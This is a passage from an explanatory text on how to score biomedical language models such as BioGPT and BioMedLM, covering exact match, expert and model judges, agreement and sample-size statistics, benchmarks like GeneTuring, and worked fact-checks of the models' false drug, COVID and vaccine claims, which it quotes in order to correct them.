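Exact match compares two strings of characters, usually after a program has removed capital letters and punctuation. It takes almost no effort, and everyone who applies it to the same answers gets the same score, but that score is usually too low. In *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023), a test of questions about pictures, exact match agreed with human judgement on 68 percent of answers, and in every disagreement it rejected an answer that the human would have accepted. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) lists the usual causes, which include synonyms, reordered words and answers with more or less detail than the key. *CaresAI at BioCreative IX Track 1* (2025) reports that answers to biomedical questions also failed, despite having the correct content, because of extra words or a different format. BioGPT and BioMedLM are especially prone to this because they keep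 writing after naming a drug, so the tester needs a fixed rule for where the answer ends, such as the first comma or full stop.

Adding synonyms helps, but no list is complete. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) compared a synonym-based program with a language model on 17,722 facts that a set of social-service notes should have contained. In 2,994 cases, or 17 percent, the language model found the fact under a name missing from the list. In another 1,592, the notes conveyed the fact only by paraphrase. The program made the opposite error, matching text that did not convey the fact, 129 times. No one checked the language model's decisions by hand, so these counts are rough. Long answers are even harder to score. In *HIVMedQA* (2025), a test on HIV care, the score for word overlap between models' answers and reference answers reached only about 0.50 out of 1, even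 with medical synonyms.

A scorer can also accept a wrong answer because it looks like the right one. In *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026), GPT-5 checked whether pairs of biomedical names meant the same thing, and it matched "eGFP-SD36" with "eGFP-SD40", which are different constructs. Its results agreed with a manual review in 76.9 percent of one set of comparisons and 81.6 percent of another. Similarly, a program that ignores small spelling differences could accept a dangerous mix-up between hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure.

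### Experts and model judges

An expert can accept a synonym that isn't on any list and reject a false sentence that includes the right name. But experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected physicians' scores on five clinical reasoning tasks. Physicians agreed with one another on 67 percent of scores in one task and up to 95 percent in another.

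Raw agreement can look better than it is when most answers get the same mark, as they do when a model is usually wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers each mark 10 percent of answers as right. By chance alone they would agree on $0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 82$ percent. If they actually agree on 90 percent, $\kappa$ is only 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

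Reviewers can disagree when marking the same answers. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians reached a kappa of 0.47 on 50 answers. One of them agreed with the study's author on 47 of the 50, so high agreement between two people doesn't guarantee that a third would mark the same way.

Using a language model as the judge is much cheaper. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that did so. In the 13 whose agreement rates it compares, the judge agreed with experts on 66 to 96 percent of items, with a median of 83 percent. The lowest figure came from a task much like scoring a probe, in which GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a biomedical term was correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated. Another judge agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time but with the majority only 51 percent of the time.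 Li and colleagues also found that judges sometimes reward fluent writing that contains factual errors, a serious weakness when testing BioGPT or BioMedLM, whose errors tend to be fluent.

An answer's score can depend on which model grades it. Buckley and colleagues had three leading models grade the same responses to one set of cases using the same scoring rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average of 74 percent, GPT-5 59 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 57 percent. A tester who used Gemini to grade one model and Claude to grade another could therefore measure a 17-point difference between two equally good models. Buckley and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller open model on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task, which raised its agreement with physicians by 4 to 15 points. Putting scored examples in the prompt did not help consistently.

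Whichever model judges the answers, experts should first mark a sample of them, and the test report should state how often the model's marks matched the experts'. For short answers, a program can do much of the scoring without a judge model by accepting exact matches and listed synonyms. Experts can then read the remaining answers and spot-check the accepted ones.

### A staged method for expert scoring

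Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, Scientific Knowledge and Factuality*, designed a method that reserves experts for the decisions that need them. They applied it to BioGPT and BioGPT-Large, though not to BioMedLM. Their method has three steps, and an answer that fails one does not go on to the next:

1. **A non-expert checks the language.** The answer must be fluent, relevant to the prompt and coherent.
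2. **An expert checks the facts** against the literature or a database. If the prompt asks which fungus makes a compound, the expert first checks the fungus and then everything else in the answer.
3. **An expert checks that the answer is specific**, meaning that it gives information about this compound and not a statement that would fit almost any.

An answer that passes the first step but fails the second counts as a hallucination.

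Wysocka and colleagues tested 11 models on ten compounds that fungi produce, five of them with antibiotic activity. They took the links between compounds and fungi from Wikidata. The papers supporting these links were published by 2019, so BioGPT's training text probably covered many of them. Four prompts asked for a definition, for example by having the model complete "Ergosterol is a substance". Another 11 asked which fungus produces the compound, as in "Ergosterol is produced by the fungus". This gave 440 definitions and 1,210 answers about sources, 1,650 in all.

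Two reviewers marked the answers independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed. One reviewer had a doctorate in microbiology and chemistry, the other in biochemical pharmacology, and both had helped design the study.

The first step removed 33 percent of the definitions and 46 percent of the source answers, which left 945 of the 1,650 answers for fact-checking. The two experts also did this first step, so the reduction in expert work is an estimate. It assumes that non-experts would have made the same decisions, which the study did not test.

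### What the expert reviewers found

The table shows results for four of the models. Wysocka and colleagues ran ChatGPT and GPT-4 in March 2023, so those two rows are for early versions. The results for definitions are from each model's best prompt, and the results for source answers are from all 11 prompts.

| Model | Definitions: true / also specific (of 10) | Sources (of 110): named a fungus | Named a correct fungus | Wholly correct | Also specific |
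|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioGPT | 5 / 1 | 57 | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| BioGPT-Large | 4 / 4 | 74 | 44 | 18 | 14 |
| ChatGPT | 7 / 6 | 101 | 49 | 35 | 35 |
| GPT-4 | 8 / 8 | 77 | 56 | 48 | 48 |

BioGPT's definitions scored higher for truth than those of BioGPT-Large, a model four times its size, but lower once they also had to be specific. For example, BioGPT wrote that alternariol "is a compound with a wide range of biological activities", which was marked true, and it wrote much the same about other compounds. Vague statements are also hard to mark consistently. The reviewers accepted the one about alternariol but rejected one that said verrucarin A has a unique structure and mechanism of action, and it isn't obvious why the first is true and the second false. Checking for specificity before truth would avoid such decisions.

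Other errors were small but definite. BioGPT wrote that the compound aphidicolin inhibits the enzymes DNA polymerase alpha and beta but not gamma. The reviewers marked this as false because aphidicolin has no effect on the beta form, though the statement would have scored nearly perfectly on word overlap.

Scores for the source answers depended on whether the scorer checked only the name of the fungus or the whole answer. BioGPT-Large named a correct fungus in 44 answers, but only 18 of those were correct throughout. A program that checked only for the name would have given it more than twice the experts' score. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, which named a correct fungus in 56 answers, 48 of them correct throughout.

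BioGPT named *Aspergillus*, a common mould, in 45 of the 57 answers that named any fungus. Of those 45 answers, 11 were right according to the paper's text and 13 according to a table. Wysocka and colleagues attribute the frequency of this answer to the training text, since a PubMed search for *Aspergillus* finds almost 60,000 papers. The pattern looks like the prompt bias that Sung and colleagues measured. According to the study's data, *Aspergillus* species produce three of the ten compounds. A program that always answered "Aspergillus" would therefore have been right for at least 33 of the 110 prompts, more than twice BioGPT's 15. A test report should include the score of a constant answer like this one.

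### How much ten compounds can establish

With its best prompt, BioGPT-Large defined 4 of 10 compounds correctly and GPT-4 defined 8. Ten is a small number, and the margin of error is wide. The simple formula used earlier for PubMedQA works poorly on so few items, and for 8 out of 10 it gives an upper limit above 100 percent. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a share $p$ of $n$ items, with $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence, its limits are

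$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The interval runs from about 17 to 69 percent for 4 out of 10, and from about 49 to 94 percent for 8 out of 10.

The overlap between the two intervals is not enough to tell whether the difference could be chance. Both models defined the same ten compounds, so a better comparison uses only the compounds that one model got right and the other got wrong. In the best case for GPT-4, it was right on all four compounds that BioGPT-Large got right and on four others. If the models were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the same model with a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 12.5$ percent. Any other pattern consistent with the scores gives a higher probability. GPT-4 is probably better, and its other results also suggest this, but the difference on these ten definitions is not statistically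 significant at the usual 5 percent level.

The number of items needed depends mostly on the size of the difference. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the 5 percent level, each model needs to answer about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

items.

| True accuracies | Items needed per model |
|---|---|
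| 40% and 80% | 20 |
| 40% and 60% | 95 |
| 40% and 50% | 385 |
| 40% and 45% | 1,531 |

The formula assumes that each model answers its own set of items, and it gives somewhat too few items when the sample is very small. If both models answer the same items and tend to fail on the same ones, fewer items are enough. For a single model, about 100 items give a margin of error of 10 percentage points, and about 400 give 5. These totals apply to each reported score, so a test that scores symptoms and treatments separately needs that many items for each.

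Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results also raises the scores. Across all four definition prompts, BioGPT-Large was right 13 of 40 times (33 percent), compared with 40 percent for its best prompt. When asked for a compound's source, it named a correct fungus 40 percent of the time overall and 60 percent of the time with its best prompts. For nine of the ten compounds, at least one of the 11 prompts produced a correct fungus. Someone could describe the same model as 40, 60 or 90 percent accurate at naming sources. The fair procedure is to choose the prompt using one set of compounds and report its score on another.

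### Why 110 answers are not 110 tests

The 110 source answers per model come from 11 rewordings of ten questions, so they are not 110 independent observations. A model tends to get most rewordings of a question right or most of them wrong, depending on whether it has learned where the compound comes from. GPT-4 answered all 11 prompts correctly for four of the compounds, which accounts for 44 of its 56 correct answers.

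Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. If each of the $N$ answers belongs to a group of $m$ about the same compound, and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers within a group, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

The 110 answers would count as 110 independent answers if the correlation were 0, and as only ten if it were 1. The published counts for GPT-4 imply a correlation of at least 0.65, so its 110 answers carry as much information as about 15 independent ones at most. To get a margin of error that accounts for this correlation, a tester can repeatedly draw whole compounds at random, with all their answers, and recalculate the score each time. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* uses this method for repeated prompts. Testing 100 diseases with one prompt each gives more information than testing ten diseases with ten prompts each.

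Testing more compounds would still leave open whether results about fungal chemistry apply to medicine. BioGPT may do better on the treatment of a common disease, because far more papers mention it than mention most of these compounds, or worse, because papers disagree much more about treatments than about which fungus makes ergosterol. Wysocka and colleagues warn that models could perform differently on other biological relations. Their study is good evidence of how BioGPT and BioGPT-Large write about little-known biomedical facts, but its percentages are not estimates of clinical accuracy.

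### GeneTuring and the difference between ignorance and misunderstanding

GeneTuring is a larger test that includes both BioGPT and BioMedLM. For the 2025 version, Shang, Liao and colleagues put 1,600 questions to ten model configurations (*Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*). The questions form 16 groups of 100, on subjects such as which chromosome a gene is on or which genes are related to a disease. Shang and colleagues gave BioGPT and BioMedLM unfinished sentences, such as "The name of the gene related to [disease] is". They took the top three answers from each of these two models, asked the others every question three times, and marked all 48,000 answers by hand.

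They recorded separately whether the model understood the question, whether it said that it could not answer, and whether its answer was right. The overall score combines these outcomes:

| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| The model did not understand the question | 0 |
| The model said that it could not answer | 0 |
| The answer was wholly wrong | −1 |
| The answer was partly or fully right | Up to 1 |

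The penalty makes it worthwhile for a model to abstain, or say that it doesn't know. Under ordinary accuracy, a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. With a one-point penalty, a model that has a probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on a question with a single correct answer, so guessing raises its expected score only when $p$ is above one half. For a penalty of any size $\lambda$, the threshold is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A tester who thinks that naming a wrong drug does nine times as much harm as naming a right one does good would set $\lambda = 9$, and a model should then answer only if it is at least 90 percent likely to be right.

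BioGPT, BioMedLM and GPT-3.5 had the lowest overall scores of the ten configurations. Many of BioGPT's and BioMedLM's failures were responses that did not address the prompt, even though it was written as an unfinished sentence. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced gave relevant answers to every question. *GeneGPT* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports average scores on an earlier, smaller version of GeneTuring. BioMedLM scored 0.08 out of 1 and BioGPT 0.04, compared with 0.16 for GPT-3.

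One reason to count misunderstanding separately from ignorance is that they call for different responses. If a model misreads "The official gene symbol of gene QIP1 is", another prompt or some fine-tuning may bring out a fact it already stores. Rewording is less likely to help if the model interprets the prompt correctly but names the wrong gene. In the fungus study, GPT-4 described ergosterol correctly but never named a fungus that makes it, so it scored 0 out of 11. BioGPT-Large, which continued the sentence, was right for most of the prompts. GPT-4's zero shows that it did not give the kind of answer the prompt required, but is weak evidence about whether it had stored one.

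The second reason is that a combined score can reward misunderstanding. If model A misunderstands 80 of 100 questions, answers 5 correctly and gets 15 wrong, its GeneTuring score is $(5 - 15)/100 = -0.10$. If model B understands all 100, answers 30 correctly and gets 70 wrong, its score is $-0.40$. Model B recalls six times as many facts but scores lower because misunderstood questions count as zero. BioGPT and BioMedLM finished near the bottom despite this advantage. A report should therefore give the number of questions misunderstood, declined, answered wrongly and answered correctly, as well as the combined score.

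Scoring abstentions needs the same care. Shang and colleagues found that models often declined to identify a DNA sequence but rarely declined to convert a gene's database identifier into its usual name, even though GPT-4o got 99 percent of those conversions wrong. The models abstained on questions that look difficult, which are not always the ones they get wrong. *RAmbla* (Bolton, Poyiadzi and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from BioMedLM's, tested a simpler kind of abstention by giving models a question with an irrelevant text. GPT-4 answered "Unknown" every time, but a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did so only 62 percent of the time.

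BioGPT and BioMedLM were not trained to decline to answer, so a tester can count an answer as an abstention when the model gives it a probability below a threshold chosen on separate questions. Automatic judges may miss abstentions expressed in words. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a study of simulated emergency consultations, one clinician labelled 5.3 percent of 95 conversations as avoiding the issue and another labelled 10.5 percent, while a panel of three judge models labelled none.

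### Scores with database access

GeneTuring also shows how much a score depends on what the model can look up. With web access, GPT-4o went from 99 percent wrong to 99 percent right at converting gene identifiers. SeqSnap, which Shang and colleagues made by connecting GPT-4o to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, had the best overall score. It placed 92 percent of human DNA sequences on the right chromosome, while models without such a connection scored close to zero. Web access made little difference on questions about single-letter variants in DNA, probably because few web pages mention them. Systems with web or database access look up answers instead of recalling them, so their scores belong in a separate column from those of BioGPT and BioMedLM.

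Newer models have not closed this gap by recall alone. *GeneGenie* (Abdelsalam, El-Safty and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same 1,600 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best without tools, with 253 correct answers (16 percent), while Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with access to databases and analysis software, with 1,158 (72 percent).

Abdelsalam and colleagues used exact match, so these figures can't be compared with the hand-marked scores. Exact match marked some correct answers wrong because they gave a species' scientific name when the answer key had the common one. On whether a gene codes for a protein, the six models with tools had a median score of 8 percent. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would give about 50 percent, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the low score. Abdelsalam and colleagues attribute it to ambiguous database entries and inadequate prompts. A score far below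 chance is a reason to read the answers before using the score to judge a model's knowledge.

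## Finding errors in the text the models write

Probes and exam questions produce short answers, but people who write with BioGPT or BioMedLM will mostly see whole sentences, and one sentence can mix true and false claims. To demonstrate BioGPT's fluency, Luo and colleagues printed 12 passages it wrote from prompts of a few words. They chose the passages themselves, so we can't use them to estimate an error rate. The passages are still useful for practice in finding errors, because most of the claims can be checked against public records.

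### A method for checking a passage

1. **Split the passage into single claims.** "An approved inhibitor of the androgen receptor" contains two, one about approval and one about what the drug does.
2. **Find an authority for each claim.** A drug's official label lists its approved uses. A drug database or review article describes how it works. Labels differ between countries and change over time, so the checker should note the country and date.
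3. **Mark each claim true, false, outdated or uncheckable.** A claim is outdated if an authority once supported it but has since changed its position. It is uncheckable if it is too vague, or lacks the date or source that a checker would need.
4. **Grade the harm to a reader who acts on the claim.** A simple scale is none, minor (lost time or money), serious (wrong or delayed treatment) and grave (a risk of death or permanent injury). Harm needs its own grade because some false claims are harmless, while a true claim that lacks a warning can be dangerous.
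5. **Look for what is missing.** A list of claims contains only what the model wrote, so the checker also has to compare the passage with the authority's own account.

It also helps to record the type of each error, because different types call for different checks.

| Type of error | Quickest check |
|---|---|
| Wrong class for an unfamiliar name | Look up the name before reading the rest of the passage |
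| Invented approval | Read the approved uses on the label for the country in question |
| Wrong number | Compare the numbers in the passage with one another, then with a dated source |
| Outdated claim | Look for a later decision by the same authority |
| Invented reference | Search for the exact paper, report or data set |
| Acceptance of a false premise | Ask about something that doesn't exist and see whether the model still answers |
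| Omission | Compare the passage with the label or a clinical guideline |

### A worked example: bicalutamide

When given only the name of the prostate cancer drug "Bicalutamide", BioGPT wrote one long sentence about it. The US label, ANI Pharmaceuticals' *CASODEX (bicalutamide) tablet, for oral use* (2026), lists only one use for the drug, which is treating prostate cancer that has spread. Patients take 50 mg a day with an LHRH analogue, a drug that suppresses testosterone.

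| BioGPT's claim | Verdict | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Casodex is a brand of bicalutamide | True | None |
| It blocks the androgen receptor | True | None |
| It is approved for metastatic cancer that resists castration, when the chemotherapy drug docetaxel has failed or is unsuitable | False in the US | Serious |
| It is approved for early-stage prostate cancer | False in the US | Grave |
| It is approved for metastatic cancer that still responds to castration | True, but omits the second drug | Grave |

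Old training data can't explain the two false approvals. An earlier label, the FDA's *CASODEX (bicalutamide) Tablets* (2004), gives the same single use. (The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines.)

The early-stage claim may come from approvals outside the US. CancerNetwork's *ODAC Wants More Data on Expanded Casodex Indication* reported that more than 40 countries, including Canada, had approved a 150 mg dose for early-stage disease. BioGPT's text didn't specify a country or a dose, so a checker in one of those countries might once have marked the claim true.

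The error is rated grave because the Government of Canada's *Casodex 150 mg Fact Sheet* later warned of more deaths among patients with localized cancer whose doctors were otherwise only monitoring them. Among 1,627 such patients, there were 196 deaths in the group taking the drug and 174 in the group taking a placebo. The drug group was smaller, about 780 men against 848 judging by the percentages on the current label, so the death rates were roughly 25 and 21 percent. After a median of 7.4 years, the label reports death rates of 37.7 and 32.9 percent. The hazard ratio, which compares the risk of death in the two groups over time, was 1.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.37. The trials suggest a higher risk but don't firmly establish it, which is still a strong reason not to tell men with early cancer that the drug is approved for them.

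The last claim in the table shows why step 5 matters. It is true, but it leaves out the second drug, so a reader could conclude that bicalutamide works alone. According to ANI Pharmaceuticals, two trials compared 150 mg of bicalutamide alone with castration in men with metastatic cancer. The risk of death was 25 percent higher with bicalutamide in one trial and 31 percent higher in the other, and the safety board recommended stopping the drug in these patients. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the dose was three times the approved one, but the omission still clearly matters.

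### Wrong classes for unfamiliar names

BioGPT correctly identified bicalutamide but was then wrong about its uses. It also misidentified three of the other six names that Luo and colleagues took from a drug-target data set.

| Name | BioGPT's description | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| JAK-3 | An enzyme in the Janus kinase family | Correct |
| Xylazine | A sedative and painkiller for animals that activates alpha-2 receptors | Correct |
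| Psoralen | Used with ultraviolet light against psoriasis, with a risk of skin cancer | Correct |
| Apricitabine | An approved drug for leukaemia and a related bone marrow disease | An experimental HIV drug |
| CP-673451 | An anti-inflammatory that blocks two enzymes, neutrophil elastase and cathepsin G | A blocker of the receptor for PDGF, a growth factor |
| BIIB-021 | An arthritis drug candidate that blocks a bradykinin receptor | A blocker of HSP90, a protein that helps other proteins keep their shape |

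Published reviews document what apricitabine is. The other identities are standard pharmacology, but anyone reusing these names in a test should first confirm them in a drug database.

The apricitabine passage is the most misleading. BioGPT described apricitabine as an oral form of 5-aza-2'-deoxycytidine (decitabine), a real drug for bone marrow disease, and wrote that the FDA had approved apricitabine for use with two other drugs. *HIV-1 Reverse Transcriptase Still Remains a New Drug Target*, a 2012 review, describes apricitabine as an HIV drug that had met the main goal of a mid-stage (phase IIb) trial. *The Need for Development of New HIV-1 Reverse Transcriptase and Integrase Inhibitors* also places it in development for HIV. The mistake probably comes from the name, since several cancer drugs have names ending in "-citabine". Apricitabine and decitabine are both altered versions of deoxycytidine,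 a building block of DNA, so BioGPT's description was close to the right chemistry even though it named the wrong disease.

"CP-673451" and "BIIB-021" are company code names, which don't indicate what a compound does. BioGPT still wrote a full profile of each, including animal experiments that supposedly supported it, such as a rat model of lung injury for CP-673451. Luo and colleagues commented that for very uncommon names like these, BioGPT's text "describes the names or is highly related to them". That is true of the text for psoralen, but the text for the two code names is related to them only in that it is about pharmacology.

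In a comparison with BioGPT, GPT-2 responded to the compound name CP-673451 by counting upwards and treated another, BIIB-021, as the name of a PDF file. BioGPT's text is more fluent, but GPT-2's failures are safer for a reader who doesn't know the compounds, because that reader wouldn't mistake them for answers.

A basic check would have been easy. The names came from knowledge triples that link each drug to its target, so Luo and colleagues could have compared the targets BioGPT named with those in the triples.

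The correct passages have weaknesses too. BioGPT wrote that JAK-3 has a role in cell growth, survival and migration, which is true of many enzymes, and didn't mention its main role in the immune system. Wysocka and colleagues check for this kind of vagueness in their third scoring step. The xylazine passage includes the claim that nobody has extensively studied the drug's effects on dogs' hearts, but vets have studied them for decades. Abstracts often open with a claim like this to justify a new study, and it becomes less accurate once the study is published.

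### Numbers that contradict one another

Luo and colleagues also entered five prompts about COVID-19. Given the prompt "COVID-19", BioGPT wrote that by March 11, 2020 the disease had spread to more than 200 countries, with more than 800,000 confirmed cases and more than 800,000 deaths.

A reader can reject this sentence without looking anything up, because it implies that nearly everyone with a confirmed infection had died. By that day, the World Health Organization had counted about 118,000 cases in 114 countries and about 4,300 deaths. The sentence also lists the United States and the United Kingdom as affected countries, then names the United States again.

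For "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19, BioGPT wrote that it had infected more than 390,000 people and killed more than 250,000. This implies that the virus killed

$$\frac{250{,}000}{390{,}000} \approx 64\%$$

of the people it infected. The passage gives no date, which makes it awkward to mark. Both totals are literally correct for any day after early May 2020, since they say only "more than". But when deaths passed 250,000, there were already about 3.5 million confirmed cases. The fairest verdict is that each number is true and that the comparison they invite is false.

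Numbers that add up can still be wrong. *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of LLMs for Medical Systematic Reviews* (Yun, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2023) quotes a model's claim that 22 trials had included 1,503 patients, 1,050 in one group and 453 in another. The sum is correct, but the published review counted 3,393 participants. Checking the arithmetic quickly finds some errors, but text that passes still needs a source.

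### Hydroxychloroquine: an outdated answer

BioGPT completed the prompt "The drug that can treat COVID-19 is" with hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some politicians and business leaders promoted early in the pandemic. The rest of the generated sentence gave evidence for that answer.

| BioGPT's claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine can treat COVID-19 | Outdated | The FDA allowed emergency use, then withdrew permission |
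| It stops the virus from multiplying in cell culture | True | Early laboratory experiments found this |
| It does the same in animals | False | Experiments in monkeys and hamsters found no such effect |
| The FDA approved it for COVID-19 in March 2020 | False | The FDA issued an emergency authorization, which requires less evidence than approval |
| The European Medicines Agency approved it in April 2020 | False | The agency never approved it for COVID-19 |
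| The same agency approved it in May 2020 | False | This repeats the previous claim with a new date |

The FDA issued the authorization on March 28, 2020 and revoked it on June 15. BioGPT's training text runs to the end of 2020, so it covers more than six months after the revocation.

Luo and colleagues presented the answer as a success, writing that hydroxychloroquine is "indeed noticed at MedlinePlus", the US National Library of Medicine's website for patients. In March 2023 Futurism, a technology news site, pointed out that the MedlinePlus page contains a warning against relying on the drug. According to the page, "clinical studies showed that hydroxychloroquine is unlikely to be effective" and some patients had serious side effects such as an irregular heartbeat, so the FDA cancelled the authorization.

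Hoifung Poon, a Microsoft research director who worked on BioGPT, replied to Futurism that the training papers date from before 2021, "prior to most studies of truly effective COVID treatments". He added that the team mentioned MedlinePlus only "to verify that the generation is not from hallucination".

The first reply explains why BioGPT could not name treatments discovered later, but not why it named one that researchers had already rejected. As Futurism notes, papers in PubMed before 2021 already reflected the consensus against hydroxychloroquine. BioGPT could have named dexamethasone, a steroid that a large trial had shown in mid-2020 to reduce deaths, or remdesivir, an antiviral that the FDA had approved in October 2020. It did write about remdesivir's approval when the prompt was worded slightly differently, as "The treatment of COVID-19".

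Poon's second reply has some merit. Many real papers discuss hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19, so BioGPT did not invent the connection. But finding a drug and a disease on the same page shows only that someone has written about both, and in this case the page contradicted the claim. The check also covered only the drug's name, not the European approvals, which never happened.

An "outdated" verdict can therefore have two causes. Sometimes the evidence changes after a model's training text ends, and newer text would help. Here the evidence changed before the training text ended, but BioGPT still repeated the earlier view. Adding newer papers alone may not correct this, because training favours whatever most of the papers say.

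The harm grade for the first claim should be grave. Besides the effects on the heart, at least one person died after taking what he believed to be hydroxychloroquine, according to Futurism.

### False premises and invented sources

Luo and colleagues' last prompt was "Omicron variants of SARS-CoV-2". Scientists identified Omicron in late 2021, almost a year after BioGPT's training text ended. BioGPT wrote that researchers had isolated these variants from patients and shown them to be highly pathogenic in mice and ferrets. It could not have learned this from a paper about Omicron, so it invented these findings, regardless of what later experiments showed. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the model had no information about Omicron, but they still judge its text more fluent and relevant than GPT-2's.

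Futurism also asked BioGPT about things that don't exist. When asked how many ghosts haunt an average American hospital, BioGPT answered 1.4 and cited the American Hospital Association, which has published no such figure. When asked how ghosts affect the length of a hospital stay, it wrote that patients who see the ghosts of relatives do worse than those who see unrelated ghosts. Both answers repeated the false premise that hospitals have ghosts.

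The ghost answers are harmless because no one would act on them, and they are useful because they isolate the behaviour. No paper reports the figure of 1.4 for ghosts, so the model must have produced it from the form of the question. Asking for the survival rate of a made-up disease would test the same behaviour, and the answer would look much more believable.

Futurism's questions about vaccines and autism are more serious. Researchers have found no causal link between the two, and the study that claimed to show one was retracted. Three versions of the question produced three different answers:

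- Vaccines are "one of the possible causes of autism", although the answer added that it was not arguing for or against vaccination.
- Vaccines do not cause autism, but the US withdrew the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine over concerns about it. No such withdrawal took place.
- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had recently reported a possible link. It had not.

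The second answer gets the main point right but then gives a false reason to doubt it. A scorer who graded only the opening words would count it as correct. The first and third answers could cause serious harm by leading a parent to refuse a vaccine.

These results come from news reporting that had no sampling plan. Futurism doesn't report how many questions it asked, how many answers were acceptable, or which version and settings of BioGPT it used. Reporters also have reason to print the strangest answers. The tests show that BioGPT can produce such text, including after small changes in wording, but not how often it does. *Hospital ghosts?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, repeated the findings without new tests, so it is not independent confirmation.

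Microsoft did not dispute the answers. A spokesperson declined to directly answer questions about accuracy and said BioGPT was meant for researchers, not for diagnosing consumers. Poon called it a research project that Microsoft had released so others could reproduce and verify the work. Katie Link, a medical student and engineer at Hugging Face, which hosted a public demonstration of the model, agreed that open release was valuable. She told Futurism that the model needed a clear disclaimer, which it lacked at the time, and that Microsoft's benchmarks probably did not reflect real use.

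### BioMedLM's answers to patients

BioMedLM's best-known examples look different because they come from the version fine-tuned for patients' questions. Bolton and colleagues printed its answers to five of them, about vitamin D, arthritis, back pain, blocked ears and diarrhoea. The answers read like a hospital's patient leaflet and often refer the reader to a healthcare provider. Bolton and colleagues judged the answers "generally accurate" but did not score them, and said they planned a more formal evaluation.

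Most of the claims are true. The vitamin D answer is right that the vitamin is fat-soluble, that oily fish, eggs and fortified milk are sources, and that deficiency causes rickets in children. It ends with the claim that about 1 in 10 people in the United States are deficient, which Bolton and colleagues marked as wrong, giving the true figure as 35 percent. They also wrote that both numerical examples in their table appeared to be wrong, but the printed answers contain only this one statistic.

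The paper's correction is not reliable either. It cites no source for the 35 percent and doesn't define deficiency, though the figure depends heavily on the definition. In the US national health survey for 2011 to 2014, about 5 percent of people had blood levels of vitamin D below 30 nanomoles per litre, the stricter threshold. Another 18 percent had between 30 and 50, which some experts also call deficient, bringing the total to 23 percent. Other surveys and age groups give higher figures, so 35 percent is possible, but BioMedLM's 10 percent is closer to the strict figure than the correction is. Neither number can be checked as written, so there is no good basis for replacing one with the other.

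The other four answers contain few clearly false statements, and their main fault is omission:

- **Blocked ears.** The answer offers medicated drops, surgically inserted tubes and ear surgery. It never mentions earwax, a very common cause, or the simple ways to soften and remove it.
- **Diarrhoea.** The answer discusses antibiotics and treating the cause but doesn't tell the reader to drink fluids. Dehydration is the main danger, especially for small children and older people.
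- **Back pain.** The answer lists spinal infection among the most common causes, although it is rare. It leaves out strained muscles, which are common.
- **Arthritis.** The answer covers painkillers, physical therapy and surgery, but not the drugs that slow joint damage in rheumatoid arthritis.

An evaluation that counted only false claims would score these answers highly. That could be misleading, because the most serious fault in the diarrhoea answer is an omission. For patient questions, a tester should list in advance what a safe answer must include and score each answer against that list. The referrals to a healthcare provider reduce the harm somewhat, but they also make it easy for an answer to sound responsible without saying much.

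### What reviewers noticed in longer texts

Yun and colleagues tested models on a harder task, summarizing all the evidence on a medical question. They gave the titles of 32 recent Cochrane reviews to BioMedLM, ChatGPT and Galactica, a scientific model from Meta. They chose reviews whose latest versions the models could not have seen in training and provided no source documents, so the models had to rely on recall. Galactica received each title in two formats, which made 128 texts in all, 32 of them from BioMedLM.

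The researchers then sorted features of the texts into 11 groups. They recorded 107 cases in which a text contradicted itself or the published review, and 27 in which it agreed with the review. They also found 111 cases of short or incomplete text and 63 of other unwanted output, such as an invented reference or the abstract of a single study in place of a review. These totals combine all three models, so they are weak evidence about BioMedLM. The test for agreement was also lenient. The paper gives the text with 1,503 patients instead of 3,393 as an example of agreement because it had the right number of trials.

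One BioMedLM text is available in print. The prompt was the title of a review on calcium, vitamin D and bone density in women before menopause. BioMedLM apparently added "a randomised controlled trial" to the title, then discussed several other studies, as the middle of a paper might. Two problems in the text are visible without medical knowledge. It describes a study of 238 women split into groups of 123 and 116, which add up to 239. It also reports that a recent review found too little evidence of a benefit from calcium, then reports a significant benefit in the next sentence. The text cites studies by author and year, so a checker would have to search for each one to learn whether it exists.

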